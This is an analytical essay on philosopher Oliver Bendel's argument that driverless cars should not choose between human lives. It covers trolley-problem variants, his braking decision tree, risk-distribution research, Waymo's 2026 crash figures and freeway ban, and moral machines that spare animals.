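# Oliver Bendel on why driverless cars should not choose between human lives

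## Who Oliver Bendel is and what he means by a moral machine

Oliver Bendel is a German philosopher and information systems scholar at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland. He works in machine ethics, which studies and builds machines that follow moral rules. Bendel holds that a driverless car in ordinary traffic should not choose between human lives, either by counting its possible victims or by rating them on features such as age or health.

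Bendel's objection concerns one kind of decision, choosing between human lives, and the places where a car is likely to face it. He does not oppose driverless cars or moral machines in general. In *Der Roboter im Roboter* (2016), a magazine essay on the car of the future, he imagines cars that drive off alone to fetch a pizza or carry a second robot to load a sofa. He has also spent years building moral machines.

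### Machine ethics as a design discipline

Bendel studied philosophy and information science, then earned a doctorate in information systems at the University of St. Gallen. His thesis was about anthropomorphic agents, software characters with human traits that guide people through learning programs. He admits in the same essay that he was wrong to be sure these agents would soon be widely used in schools and offices. The later excitement about chatbots surprised him. In 2012 he turned to machine ethics, where he focused on driverless cars, civilian drones, care and therapy robots, and chatbots.

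Most branches of applied ethics reflect on what people do. Bendel calls machine ethics a design discipline because its practitioners also make things, working with engineers from robotics and artificial intelligence. He explains the idea in an essay for *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst*, an issue of the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, which Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes. He writes that philosophers have always run thought experiments and can now build artefacts to experiment with.

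The GOODBOT, a chatbot, is an example of such a project. One of Bendel's students asked chatbots on company websites questions such as whether to commit suicide. Most gave angry, uncomprehending or cryptic replies, as Bendel recounts in ict's *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013). Only one offered a telephone hotline, but it was a national hotline and no use to the person the student was pretending to be. In 2013 and 2014, other students built a better bot using seven rules Bendel had drafted. According to Bendel (2015), in *Robots between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, one rule forbade the bot to hurt the user and another forbade it to lie without making clear that it was lying. These two rules can conflict, so the students ranked them. The GOODBOT tells the truth unless the truth would hurt the user. In that case it first tries to avoid the question, and it lies only if the user insists.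 In an emergency it identifies the user's country from their internet address and gives a hotline there.

Other prototypes followed, including LADYBIRD, a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, and the LIEBOT, which looks up a correct answer and then twists it using one of seven strategies. *Abstracts*, Bendel's web page of summaries of his papers, lists a more recent chatbot, Miss Tammy, which he and Myriam Rellstab finished in February 2025. They gave a commercial language model a collection of online etiquette rules, and in tests with pupils aged 14 to 16, the chatbot did better than the unmodified model on politeness, appropriateness and clarity.

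Bendel defends building a machine that lies by separating research from use. He wants as few bans as possible on machine ethics in the laboratory, and he does not regard every prototype as a model for a product. In *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, a chapter in a handbook he edited, Bendel (2019) supports a ban on the use of combat robots, for which he has signed petitions, but he does not oppose research on them. Being able to give a machine morals does not oblige machine ethicists to do so. Bendel takes a similar position on driverless cars. He has studied how one might program a car to choose between people, but he advises against using such a program on the road.

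### What "moral" means when the machine has no will

Bendel uses "machine morality" as others use "artificial intelligence", to name what a discipline tries to simulate. In his view, a machine cannot be good or evil because it has no will. It can compare options and apply a rule that somebody gave it, or estimate the consequences of each option and then apply a rule. He likens most moral machines to human fundamentalists, who stick stubbornly to what others have drilled into them. Machines that learn could develop their own morality, which he finds interesting and potentially very dangerous.

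A moral decision in this sense requires little. In *Roboterethik*, Loh reports an example from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two early writers on the subject. If engineers program a driverless train to stop at once whenever people are on the track, the train already "judges" in a minimal sense. It does not have to weigh one person against another to do so, and Bendel's position depends on the distinction between this minimal judging and weighing people against each other.

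Bendel differs from some of his colleagues on which morality to give a machine. In ti&m's *Digital ethics*, an interview with an IT company, he says that researchers such as Susan L. Anderson want machines to keep to moral codes more reliably than people do, and even to set people an example. He would rather give the machine the moral beliefs of an individual, such as its owner, through a menu of settings. In his view, a machine cannot bear guilt and responsibility stays with humans, but it is hard to decide which of the inventors, managers, developers and operators should answer for the machine.

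### The trolley problem on the road

The dilemma behind most debates about driverless cars is the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone could divert it to another track where one person is standing. May they accept that person's death to save the five? The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added a version in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man onto the rails. The numbers are the same, but whoever pushes the man causes his death intentionally, while whoever diverts the trolley only tolerates a death.

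In the 2015 paper Bendel adapted both versions to road traffic. In his robot car problem, the brakes of a driverless car fail as it speeds towards five people. It could pass them on one side, but would hit a man there who cannot jump clear. Bendel regards this as essentially Foot's problem. In his adaptation of Thomson's version, the brakes fail again, the steering allows only tiny corrections, and there are two groups in the lane. A fat man whose body would stop the car stands in front of one group. The car can kill him and so save the people behind him, or steer towards the other group and risk more deaths. Bendel calls this problem related to the original but not identical. He devised the first form of the robot car problem in 2012 and presented it in Prague the next year. It involved two unrelated adults and three children, so age was a factor as well as number. One of his students wrote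 a formula for scoring the victims.

Bendel also adapts a thought experiment that goes back to the ancient philosopher Carneades. Two shipwrecked people reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and one kills the other to survive. In Bendel's version, Carneades' lay-by, a heavy truck comes the wrong way down a motorway. A driverless car can save its occupant only by pulling into a tiny lay-by, but a second driverless car is heading for the same spot. The thought experiment asks whether either car may let the other's occupant die.

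The two cases differ in who is initially in danger. In the robot car problem, the defective car is itself the threat and has to select someone to bear the damage, which Bendel calls "One against all". At the lay-by, the threat comes from the truck and both occupants are in its path, so he thinks the case might even count as self-defence. He finds the options there less cynical, including letting the cars throw dice. For the robot car problem, he considers fixed rules, a calculation of consequences, a random generator, and a car that destroys itself and its passengers because whoever causes the accident should bear it. He does not pick one in 2015. He suggests that machines might become more humble by working through such dilemmas and leave the decision to humans when in doubt, but a car whose brakes have just failed has no time to ask anyone.

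Bendel thinks people who dismiss the trolley problem as unrealistic misunderstand its purpose. In the bpb essay he argues that nobody expects to find five people tied up near a switch, and that the case is meant to reveal our moral attitudes and show how different ethical theories would handle it. He still uses it this way. In a 2025 study, Sahan Hatemo, Bendel and two colleagues put three trolley scenarios to the open language models LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen, varied the age, nationality and gender mentioned in the prompts, and compared the answers with survey data from humans. Mistral tended to intervene too much and Qwen intervened less, while nationality in particular shifted the models' choices. The study measures bias in the models and gives no reason to let one control a car.

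### Simple and complex moral machines

Bendel distinguishes between simple and complex moral machines to decide which machines should have morals at all. He sets out the distinction in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, a paper for a 2016 symposium on artificial intelligence. A simple moral machine follows a few moral rules in the standard situations its makers developed it for, or decides correctly by observing and by consulting cases in its memory. A complex moral machine has to master many morally charged situations.

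Bendel's examples of simple moral machines are wind turbines that shut down when they detect approaching birds or bats, and 3D printers that check a file and do not print it if it is for a pistol. His examples of complex ones are driverless cars in accidents with people in conventional traffic, and military drones programmed to kill particular people. Critics like to use the complex cases against moral machines in general. Bendel replies that people fail in these situations too, however rational or compassionate they are, because hardly anyone could master them.

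Bendel offers the terms "simple" and "complex" for orientation and sees no need for a sharp border between them. He counts driverless cars as complex moral machines but also lists them among the simple ones, because they can use cameras and night vision to tell humans from animals and set priorities. So the label depends more on the task than on the device. A designer can turn a complex machine into a simple one by narrowing its task enough. For example, a car could brake for every human without comparing them and make finer distinctions only among animals.

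"Simple" sometimes means here that the machine needs few rules, though, and sometimes that little is at stake for people. A camera can't easily judge an animal's species, age and health at night. The decision looks simple to Bendel partly because he expects few people to object if a car prefers one species to another, but he concedes that people value animals very differently. Someone who thinks a dog's life matters nearly as much as a person's will not find the animal case so easy.

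Bendel does not want moral machines in civilian life where human lives are at stake. In *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, his written answers to a committee of the German parliament, Bendel (2016) opposed complex moral machines that decide whether humans live or die. In the magazine essay of the same year, he accepts them at most in extreme cases, such as a threat from an evil power, and adds that the road is not a battlefield.

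### Open and closed worlds

The number of moral conflicts a machine encounters depends a good deal on where it works. Bendel refers to closed, half-open and open worlds but does not define them. A robot vacuum cleaner moves in a closed or half-open world and makes simple decisions. He considers a lawn a relatively complex environment for a robot mower, a meadow more complex, and city streets and country roads highly complex.

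Developers cannot foresee an open world in enough detail. They write the rules in advance and then leave the machine alone. When a situation they foresaw turns out a little differently, the rule no longer quite fits, and the machine may then kill a beetle in a living room or a person in a city.

Bendel also gives the example of a scientific robot on Mars or in a volcano crater, which he says rarely faces a conflict. Neither place is closed in any ordinary sense, and both are full of surprises, but there are no people there. Conflicts arise, he says, when such systems spread through society. It seems, then, that a machine can avoid moral conflicts either because its setting is predictable or because there is no one it could harm. Bendel does not separate these two conditions, and a driverless car in a city meets neither.

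Bendel does not restrict moral machines to closed worlds in his bpb essay, where he comes closest to addressing the question. He calls animal-friendly vacuum cleaners unproblematic and even helpful, and he rejects cars that count or rate human victims. But he allows that manageable situations requiring only simple decisions can arise in open worlds too, such as when a car meets an animal. The designer partly closes the open world, so to speak, by giving the machine moral rules for only a small part of what happens there. Bendel's preference for motorways over city streets has a similar effect, because it limits where the cars drive.

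Homes and roads also differ in whether people can avoid the machines, a point that Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher writing in the same issue, makes more clearly than Bendel does. A care robot at home can follow its user's moral views, and nobody has to have one. But everyone in traffic is exposed to other people's machines, so Misselhorn calls for rules that bind everybody. Bendel's idea of giving a machine its owner's morals works for a vacuum cleaner, but with a car that might kill a stranger, the stranger's chances would depend on the settings the owner chose.

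## Why he would not let a car choose between human victims

Bendel rejects scoring accident victims, but he supervised the student who wrote a scoring formula for the robot car problem in 2012. In his bpb essay, he explains that the formula could quantify possible victims, by counting them and offsetting one group against another, and qualify them, by rating them on personal features.

### The student's formula

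Bendel describes the formula slightly differently in two texts. In the bpb essay, he names sex, age and looks among its features. In the 2015 paper, he lists age, health and the number of persons, and says that the formula compared the alternatives to find what seemed the best solution. Both lists are open-ended, and neither text gives the weights or explains how the formula combined the number of persons with their ages. The 2015 paper cites Bendel's *Towards Machine Ethics* (2013), his paper for the Prague conference, as the source for the formula.

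The criterion a car uses can change whom it kills, as an invented example shows (it does not use the student's formula). Suppose a car's brakes fail. Five people who each have 5 years left to live are straight ahead, and one child with 70 years left is to the side. If the car minimizes deaths, it swerves and kills the child. If it minimizes lost years of life, it drives on, because the five people would lose 25 years in total and the child would lose 70.

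A designer might try to respect both criteria by adding them up:

loss = deaths + k × years of life lost

The harm from driving on is then 5 + 25k, and the harm from swerving is 1 + 70k. They are equal when k is 4/45, which means that 11.25 years of life count as much as one additional death. If the designer sets k slightly higher, the car hits the five people, and if k is slightly lower, it hits the child. Better sensors would not help the designer set k, because it is a value judgement that somebody has to make before the car is sold.

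Bendel writes in the bpb essay that he and his student found both methods problematic at the time. Qualifying usually means discriminating, and anyone who quantifies has to explain why three people must be worth more than two. In the ti&m interview, he says they advised against using the formula.

Bendel's argument about discrimination relies on a premise many people share, that nobody should die for being old or male. It does not apply to a car that considers only the number of people. He challenges counting with a question rather than an argument, which leaves its supporters to justify it.

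In the 2015 paper, Bendel also asks whether people are only the sum of their data in such a situation, and whether someone might manipulate the data to come out of an accident as the winner. A car that spares the young or the healthy gives people a motive to appear young or healthy to it. He adds that moral machines make errors. These practical worries mostly concern qualifying, since the number of people is harder to fake than their age or health.

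### What he said in 2016

The 2015 paper is more exploratory than Bendel's later work. He notes that causing as few deaths as possible follows classic utilitarian principles, which might allow a car to actively kill one person to save a group. He thinks machine ethics could produce decisions that are bearable and understandable, if not always correct. He also wonders whether autonomous systems carry risks that nobody can assess and should therefore be banned. He describes the formula without advising against it. He later dated that advice to 2012, so the paper is probably best read as a survey of options and not as evidence that he once favoured scoring.

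By 2016, Bendel had decided that cars should not choose between human victims. In his essay for the magazine *swissfuture*, he describes a machine that compares alternatives and rationally chooses one. He writes that this sounds wonderful, but that he does not want cars to decide about human life and death in this way. In his view, the road is not a battlefield, and machines that let the girl live and kill the pensioner do not belong there.

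He said much the same to the press that year. Excerpts appear in Straumann (2016), *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse*, and other posts on his institute's blog. He told the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* that he found letting machines decide about human lives "difficult and hardly acceptable". The newspaper stated in its headline that human lives are not a quantity to compute. In *Der Spiegel* he called it disastrous to leave complex moral decisions to machines. The *SonntagsZeitung* reported that he advised against letting machines decide about life and death and warned against a one-sided choice of ethical models.

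Most of this is assertion. Someone who believes that a car should save as many people as possible will agree that the road is not a battlefield and still want the car to swerve. They also don't have to think of people as mere quantities, since they may want to save five people because each of the five matters. In the same *SonntagsZeitung* article, a Daimler lawyer, Klaus Schartel, gave a legal reason instead, saying that German law does not permit anyone to program a car to decide for one person and thereby against another.

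Bendel told *Der Sonntag* that a human driver may face no moral question in an accident because everything happens too fast. A machine, he said, has more than reflexes. It can make many observations and assessments and instantly decide whether to drive on, swerve or brake. So a moral decision may arise for the machine that would not arise for a human driver.

This helps explain why people would judge a car maker more harshly than a driver. A driver who swerves in panic has not chosen a victim, while a developer who writes a rule about whom to hit has had months to think about it. But the argument shows only that the decision is new and serious, not that the car should refrain from making it. The machine's speed could just as well be a reason to let it decide. In the same bpb issue, Misselhorn reports that some authors would leave moral decisions to machines in especially precarious situations,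 such as war, because machines can decide in fractions of a second, when humans can no longer decide consciously. Bendel therefore needs a further premise, that deliberately selecting a victim is worse than leaving the outcome to reflexes, even if selecting one means that fewer people die.

### Where Misselhorn agrees with him

Misselhorn's essay does not mention Bendel and supports him only in part. She discusses a car that must risk either the lives of its occupants or those of children playing in the road. She writes that it is unclear how the car should decide, and having to settle the matter in advance seems problematic to her. A human driver could decide on the spot whether to risk their own life for the children, but a programmed car takes that freedom away.

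Her reason is hard to reconcile with Bendel's, however, because Misselhorn assumes that the driver has time to choose, whereas Bendel thinks the driver probably has only reflexes. If he is right, there is little freedom to protect in most accidents. Her objection also applies to any behaviour fixed in advance, including a rule that the car always stays in its lane. It does not cover the robot car problem with an empty car, where both possible victims are strangers and nobody is deciding about their own life.

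She also lists points in favour of moral machines, namely that they do not act on irrational impulses or under emotional stress, and that increasingly autonomous technology may make them unavoidable. She leaves open which ethical basis the machines should use and wants society to debate it. Nothing in her essay rules out a society deciding, after that debate, that cars should save the greater number.

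### Dice, intuition and extreme cases

If both counting and rating are objectionable, a designer could let chance decide. Bendel lists this option in the 2015 paper and notes that some authors and companies have proposed it. In the 2016 essay he rejects this option in one short sentence, without giving a reason.

Bendel needs a separate argument against a coin toss, because his objections to the formula do not apply to it. A coin toss ignores age and sex, and it does not treat three people as worth more than two. In the example above, it would give the child and the five others the same chance of survival. It would also cause three deaths on average, where counting heads causes one. Bendel could object to the higher average only if he thought that the number of deaths matters. He could more consistently reply that a machine that draws lots is still deciding about life and death, and that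 it may steer the car at a bystander who was in no danger, for no reason.

He is more open to an "intuitive machine", an idea from Frank M. Rinderknecht, the head of the concept car company Rinspeed. Bendel says that one can think about it, but he does not explain what such a machine would be. There is a hint in his 2015 paper, where he considers machines that acquire virtues such as justice and courage, and remarks that human character also includes empathy and intuition. The right action would then follow from the machine's character rather than from a calculation.

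Training a car on examples instead of giving it a formula seems unlikely to help. Raúl Rojas, a computer scientist who develops driverless cars, says in an interview in the bpb issue that machines have no intuition, and that a system trained on millions of pictures can recognise a cat but cannot explain why it is one. A car trained in this way might still favour a girl over a pensioner, and that preference would be harder to find than in a formula, where anyone can read the weights.

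Bendel's objection is not absolute, because he makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a threat from an evil power. By "extreme" he seems to mean an attack outside ordinary civilian life. A large number of lives at stake cannot be enough, or a car heading for a large enough crowd would qualify. He says that people should build machines of this kind "at most" in such cases, which is weaker than saying that they should build them. He also supports a ban on the use of combat robots, so it is not obvious which machines the exception would still allow.

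### A car cannot avoid deciding

Bendel concedes that a car which refuses to choose still hits somebody. In the bpb essay, he adapts the communication theorist Paul Watzlawick's claim that people cannot avoid communicating, and writes that a driverless car cannot "not decide". Even if it carries straight on in an accident, it does so because a developer made it behave that way.

This is a large concession, because it means Bendel cannot claim that a car without a scoring formula leaves the matter to fate. He can still defend a distinction between rules that compare victims and rules that do not. If every car whose brakes have failed stays in its lane, the developer has decided that the people ahead will die, but nobody dies because they are old or alone.

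In the example, though, four more people die under the rule than if the car swerved, and the developer could have known this beforehand. Whether that matters depends on whether people are as responsible for deaths they foresaw and could have prevented as for deaths they selected. Foot's and Thomson's trolley cases raise much the same question, and Bendel does not settle it. He recommends caution with the moral rules that people teach a car and with moral abilities that it acquires by itself, and he would restrict where it drives. Such restrictions make the case rarer, but the developer still has to decide what the car should do when it happens.

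### Saving the greater number

Many people think that a car that has to kill somebody should kill one person rather than five. Bendel asks why three people should be worth more than two, but supporters of this view do not have to claim that they are. They can ask what the six people would have agreed to before they knew where they would be standing. If each is equally likely to be in any of the six places, each has a five in six chance of dying if the car drives on and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all six would have a reason to prefer swerving.

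That is a good answer to his question, and he would have to attack its assumptions. People are not equally likely to be in any place, so someone who usually walks or cycles alone would regularly bear the risk for people who travel in groups. The bystander was also in no danger until the car turned towards them.

The argument may also have a consequence its supporters do not want. If the six people do not know their ages either, and care about how many years they will lose, they should prefer that the car drives on, because each would then lose about 4 years on average, compared with almost 12 if it swerved. An argument based on the number of people saved would then favour one child over five people near the end of their lives. Supporters can avoid this by ruling out age, but they then need a separate reason for doing so, and Bendel's objection to discrimination is an obvious candidate.

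Bendel could also reply that a popular intuition is not a justification. But he can't dismiss public opinion entirely. Straumann notes that *Der Spiegel* reported Bendel's view that people's acceptance of driverless cars depends partly on whether the answers to these ethical questions satisfy them.

### Risk in ordinary driving

The objections so far concern crashes, but Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that the problem begins earlier, because every manoeuvre distributes risk among road users. A car that moves away from a lorry, for example, may move closer to a cyclist. They describe risk as a function of how likely an accident is and how severe it would be. In their view, simple rules such as "hit the brakes" do not avoid the ethical question, because the car has already distributed risk through the distances it keeps.

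In another invented example, an empty driverless car travels between a car with five people and a car with one. If it keeps to the middle of its lane, it collides with each car once per million trips, and every collision kills everybody involved. That makes two collisions and six deaths. If it moves towards the car with one person, it might hit the fuller car half as often and the other car twice as often, which makes 2.5 collisions but only 4.5 deaths. Where the car should drive therefore depends on whether its engineer wants the fewest collisions or the fewest deaths.

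Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to make this kind of choice. They showed each participant one of 29 traffic situations, in which a driverless car was between two other road users, and let them move the car sideways in 99 steps. Participants learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that it became more likely the closer the car drove to another vehicle. The middle position carried the lowest overall risk. The researchers varied the number of passengers, whether the road user on the right was a motorist or a cyclist, and whether participants had to imagine themselves in the driverless car.

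On average, participants placed the car a little closer to the vehicle with fewer people. Each one-point rise in the ratio of passengers moved the driverless car about 2.3 steps further from the fuller vehicle when it was empty, and about 2.0 steps when participants imagined riding in it. They therefore accepted a higher risk of an accident for themselves. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier studies in which deaths were certain, people preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers regardless of the harm to others. Cyclists received slightly more room than motorists in some situations, although a collision was equally deadly for both.

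Participants seem to have understood what they were doing. In a follow-up, 51 people had to find the position with the lowest accident risk, and on average they put the car exactly in the middle. But of the 4,104 people who began the main survey, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and entered the study. Losing more than half of them weakens the claim that the sample represents Germany. Moving a yellow car on a screen is also very different from accepting a risk on the road.

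The survey shows what people prefer, but that does not make their preferences right. Krügel and Uhl suggest that society might accept risks if they are based on a consensus, and that developers could train driving software on the judgements of a representative sample. Such software would have to take account of the number of possible victims, which Bendel opposes.

The text does not mention Bendel, and his essays from 2015 to 2018 deal with accidents, not lane positions. He could reply that a small risk spread over many trips is different from selecting a person to die. The people in the other two vehicles are not yet victims, and almost all of them will get home safely. That difference matters morally, but it shrinks when a manufacturer puts the same software into a million cars. The manufacturer can then expect deaths and estimate how many in each group, even though it doesn't know who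 will die.

He could also tell designers to keep the car in the middle and ignore the passengers. This would extend his rule against counting to ordinary driving, but it would increase expected deaths. A ban on qualifying is harder to extend. Giving a cyclist more room than a car means treating people differently according to how they travel, and few would call that discrimination. Bendel would need to say which differences between people a car may take into account. He would need to do so even if driverless cars were kept out of cities, because a car on a motorway also drives between other vehicles.

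## What the car should do instead, and on which roads

Bendel proposes a car that brakes for any human in its way and collects no further information about them, instead of scoring victims. He designs it in his 2016 paper on simple moral machines, using an annotated decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in actions the machine can carry out. The designer's reasons are written beside each question.

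### The decision tree

The tree covers driving, and mainly one part of it, braking. It works like this:

1. The car checks whether there is an object in its lane less than 40 metres ahead.
2. If the object is a human, the car brakes hard.
3. If it is an animal, the response depends on size and species. The car should avoid hitting bigger animals and take special care with rare species, but it does not brake for insects and molluscs.
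4. If it is a thing, the car brakes when the thing is big enough to damage the car or endanger its passengers.

Once the car has recognised a human, it brakes without checking the person's age or whether they are alone. Bendel considers the car a simple moral machine because its task is so narrow. The street is still complicated, but the program responds to only a few of its features. He thinks a designer can cope with 10 to 20 questions, each of which must be answerable from the car's sensor data.

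The notes beside the questions must include moral reasons, and may add reasons of cost and operational safety. The exemption for insects shows why these notes are useful. Insects are living beings too, but a car that braked for them would brake constantly and might not move at all in the warmer months. Bendel therefore puts the purpose of driving first, and anyone who disagrees can see which reason to dispute.

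However, Bendel wants a separate tree for each task, and this one covers only braking. Suppose two people are in the lane, one on the left and one on the right, and the car cannot stop in time. It brakes, as it should, but whom it hits depends on the steering. The designer of the part of the program that controls steering faces the choice that the braking tree leaves out. The designer could allow the car to swerve only into empty space, which requires no comparison of victims, but sometimes there is no empty space.

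Hard braking can also hurt the people in the car behind. Bendel wants emergency braking systems to account for tailgating cars, but he does not mention these cars when he explains the branch for humans. Most people would probably accept a rear-end collision to save a pedestrian, but doing so means comparing harms to different people, which is the difficulty Krügel and Uhl see in simple braking rules.

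### How far ahead the car must look

Bendel notes that 40 metres may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones, and that a formula should replace the fixed value. He does not supply one, but basic physics does. If a car travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows down at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Assume that the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road.

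| Speed | Stopping distance | Result if the car starts to react 40 m from a person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m | stops 34 m short |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | stops 25 m short |
| 100 km/h | 54 m | hits the person at about 53 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 89 m | hits the person at about 100 km/h |

With these assumptions, 40 metres is enough to stop from speeds up to about 85 km/h. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed much more than doubles the distance the car needs. The formula should also account for the road surface. If rain halves the braking rate, the car needs 27 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 102 metres from 100 km/h.

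The fixed value causes the opposite problem in slow traffic. At 30 km/h, a car takes almost five seconds to cover 40 metres. If it brakes hard for everyone within that distance, it will often brake for pedestrians who would have left the lane long before it arrived.

### When braking comes too late

A formula helps only if the sensors detect the person early enough. In his *swissfuture* essay, Bendel himself objects to the idea that a car in trouble can simply brake. He writes that brakes rarely fail, but even full braking often comes too late. A human driver then swerves in desperation or suddenly sees a way out.

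For example, a child might run out from behind a parked van, 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. On the assumptions above, the car still hits the child at about 32 km/h, however good its decision tree is.

The essay mentions that the car's body could be made of rubber or plastic to soften such a collision. Google has also patented a sticky bonnet that holds on to the pedestrian, so that the impact does not throw them against a wall or in front of another car. Bendel half-jokingly compares the bonnet to flypaper and adds that a second collision might squash the victim like a mosquito. Still, measures like these reduce harm without making the car choose between people, and so does driving more slowly. At 30 km/h, the car in the example would stop 4 metres short of the child.

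Bendel's main proposal is to restrict where driverless cars drive. He expects that they will more often have to "decide" whom to kill if they are allowed into cities. He would therefore use them between settlements, above all on European-style motorways, where he thinks accidents are unlikely. In the *Der Sonntag* interview that Straumann excerpts, he says he would ban them from city traffic "im Moment" (for the moment), because cities are too complicated.

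The obvious drawback of motorways is speed. As the table shows, a car at 130 km/h needs about six times the stopping distance of a car at 50 km/h, and anyone it hits has little chance of surviving. Bendel's preference makes sense only if people on foot are rare enough on motorways to make up for this. They probably are, since pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed there. Straight roads also let the sensors detect people from further away. But road workers, police officers and people whose cars have broken down sometimes stand on motorways, and the occupants of other cars are also at risk.

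### A steering wheel for emergencies

In the same interview, Bendel says he favours hybrid cars, in which people can still intervene. Google at the time wanted to remove the steering wheel and pedals, and he calls this a mistake because it would make people powerless.

Controls will rarely help in a sudden emergency, though, because it happens too fast for a human driver, as Bendel himself has pointed out. At 100 km/h, someone who needs one second to react travels 28 metres before doing anything, while the car in the calculation above travels less than 6. A passenger who has been watching a film will need longer, and the *swissfuture* essay looks forward to film evenings in the car. Bendel imagines that the passenger's lounger will turn back into a sports seat facing the road when danger threatens, but that doesn't give the passenger any more time to react.

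The essay describes a car that fetches a pizza by itself, which is also hard to reconcile with Bendel's restrictions, because nobody is on board to take the wheel and most pizzerias are in towns.

The controls are more useful when the car can't work out what to do but there is still time to use them, for example at a closed road. Such problems have turned out to matter on motorways.

### City streets and freeways in 2026

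Driverless taxis have developed in the opposite order to the one Bendel proposed. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project he criticised, started on city streets and began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By November 2026 it provided more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides.

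That month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On November 5, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another had tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and imposed the ban on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and had gradually brought them back from late July.

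Waymo's recent incidents complicate the view that motorways are the easy case, because a construction site can make an orderly road confusing and put people on foot next to fast traffic. But they do not refute Bendel. Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries, and the cars failed to recognise a closure, which is different from having to choose a victim. Bendel also had European motorways in mind and wanted somebody on board who could intervene. Waymo in effect meets that last condition for now, since it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

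The evidence on cities is more damaging to his proposal. In September 2026, Waymo published figures for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Compared with human drivers, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Waymo puts the total reduction at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and that human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance.

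These are the company's own calculations. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind Waymo's safety claims has passed peer review, but also that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a smaller reduction of 68%. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that total crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although crashes per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

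Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, so its figures are much stronger evidence about the kind of road Bendel wanted to close to driverless cars than about the kind he preferred for them.

If they are even roughly right, banning these cars from the cities where they now drive would cause many injuries. Bendel did not consider these injuries in his 2016 remarks, perhaps because nobody could have estimated them then. He did say "for the moment", so he could drop the ban without contradicting himself. In the later interview with ti&m, after autumn 2023, he says people should not use autonomous systems at all in some contexts, partly because this would make responsibility simpler to assign. He does not say whether city traffic is still one of those contexts.

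Bendel's objection to scoring victims does not depend on the ban. Crash statistics measure how often cars hurt people, not how a car behaves when it can no longer avoid hitting somebody. Low crash rates even slightly strengthen his objection, because the rarer such cases are, the fewer lives are lost by refusing to count potential victims.

### Why the car may grade animals

Bendel would let a car make almost all the judgments about animals that he rejects for humans. It may rate them by species, age and health, and in *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) he adds that counting them can sometimes be useful too. He considers this much less problematic than with humans, especially if it protects certain species for rational and ethical reasons.

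In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals*, Bendel (2014) cites an estimate of one million animals killed on American roads every day. He also gives practical reasons for sparing them. A collision with a deer can damage the car and injure the driver, and cars that protect animals might one day sell better.

Bendel's criteria differ somewhat between his papers. In 2014 he writes that an animal's size matters less to animal ethics than its capacity to suffer, its age and health, and whether its species is endangered. His 2016 decision tree nevertheless gives bigger animals priority, probably because hitting a moose endangers the passengers and hitting a hedgehog does not. He also changes his reason for ignoring insects and snails. In 2014 he says the car cannot recognise such small creatures, but in 2016 he says braking for them would be uneconomical, which would apply even if better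 cameras let the car recognise them.

Bendel wondered in the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* whether a car could brake for the last frog of its kind. Yet he wrote in 2014 that species as such have no rights, and he doubts that they are objects of morality in the narrow sense. He can still justify special care for rare animals because most animals depend on others of their species, but that reason is weak for the last frog, which has no others left.

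The car may do all of this only if it doesn't endanger any road user. It may brake for the frog only if nobody is driving behind it, and in the ti&m interview Bendel applies the same condition to braking and swerving for tortoises and hedgehogs. Taken literally, this would rule out hard braking in most traffic. A designer could make the condition more precise by setting a minimum gap. If both cars travel at 100 km/h and brake equally well, and the driver behind needs one second to react, a gap of 28 metres is just enough to prevent a collision, so a cautious designer would require more.

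The condition also means that the car will rarely brake hard for small animals on a busy motorway. It could do so more often on quiet country roads, which might be covered by Bendel's proposal to drive between settlements. There the car could often avoid the conflict. In the 2014 paper he suggests that cars could stay away from problematic areas at certain times of day, exchange warnings about animals, or scare the animals off. He also wants cars to read animal-crossing signs.

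### The same method in a vacuum cleaner

LADYBIRD, the vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, uses the same kind of decision tree. The robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. A cat is too large to be sucked in, but a ladybird is not, so the robot stops for the ladybird and, if necessary, informs its owner. To recognise the beetle, Bendel proposes combining a colour sensor with software that looks for the spots and then identifies the whole animal. The last step is needed because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, and the robot should usually remove that.

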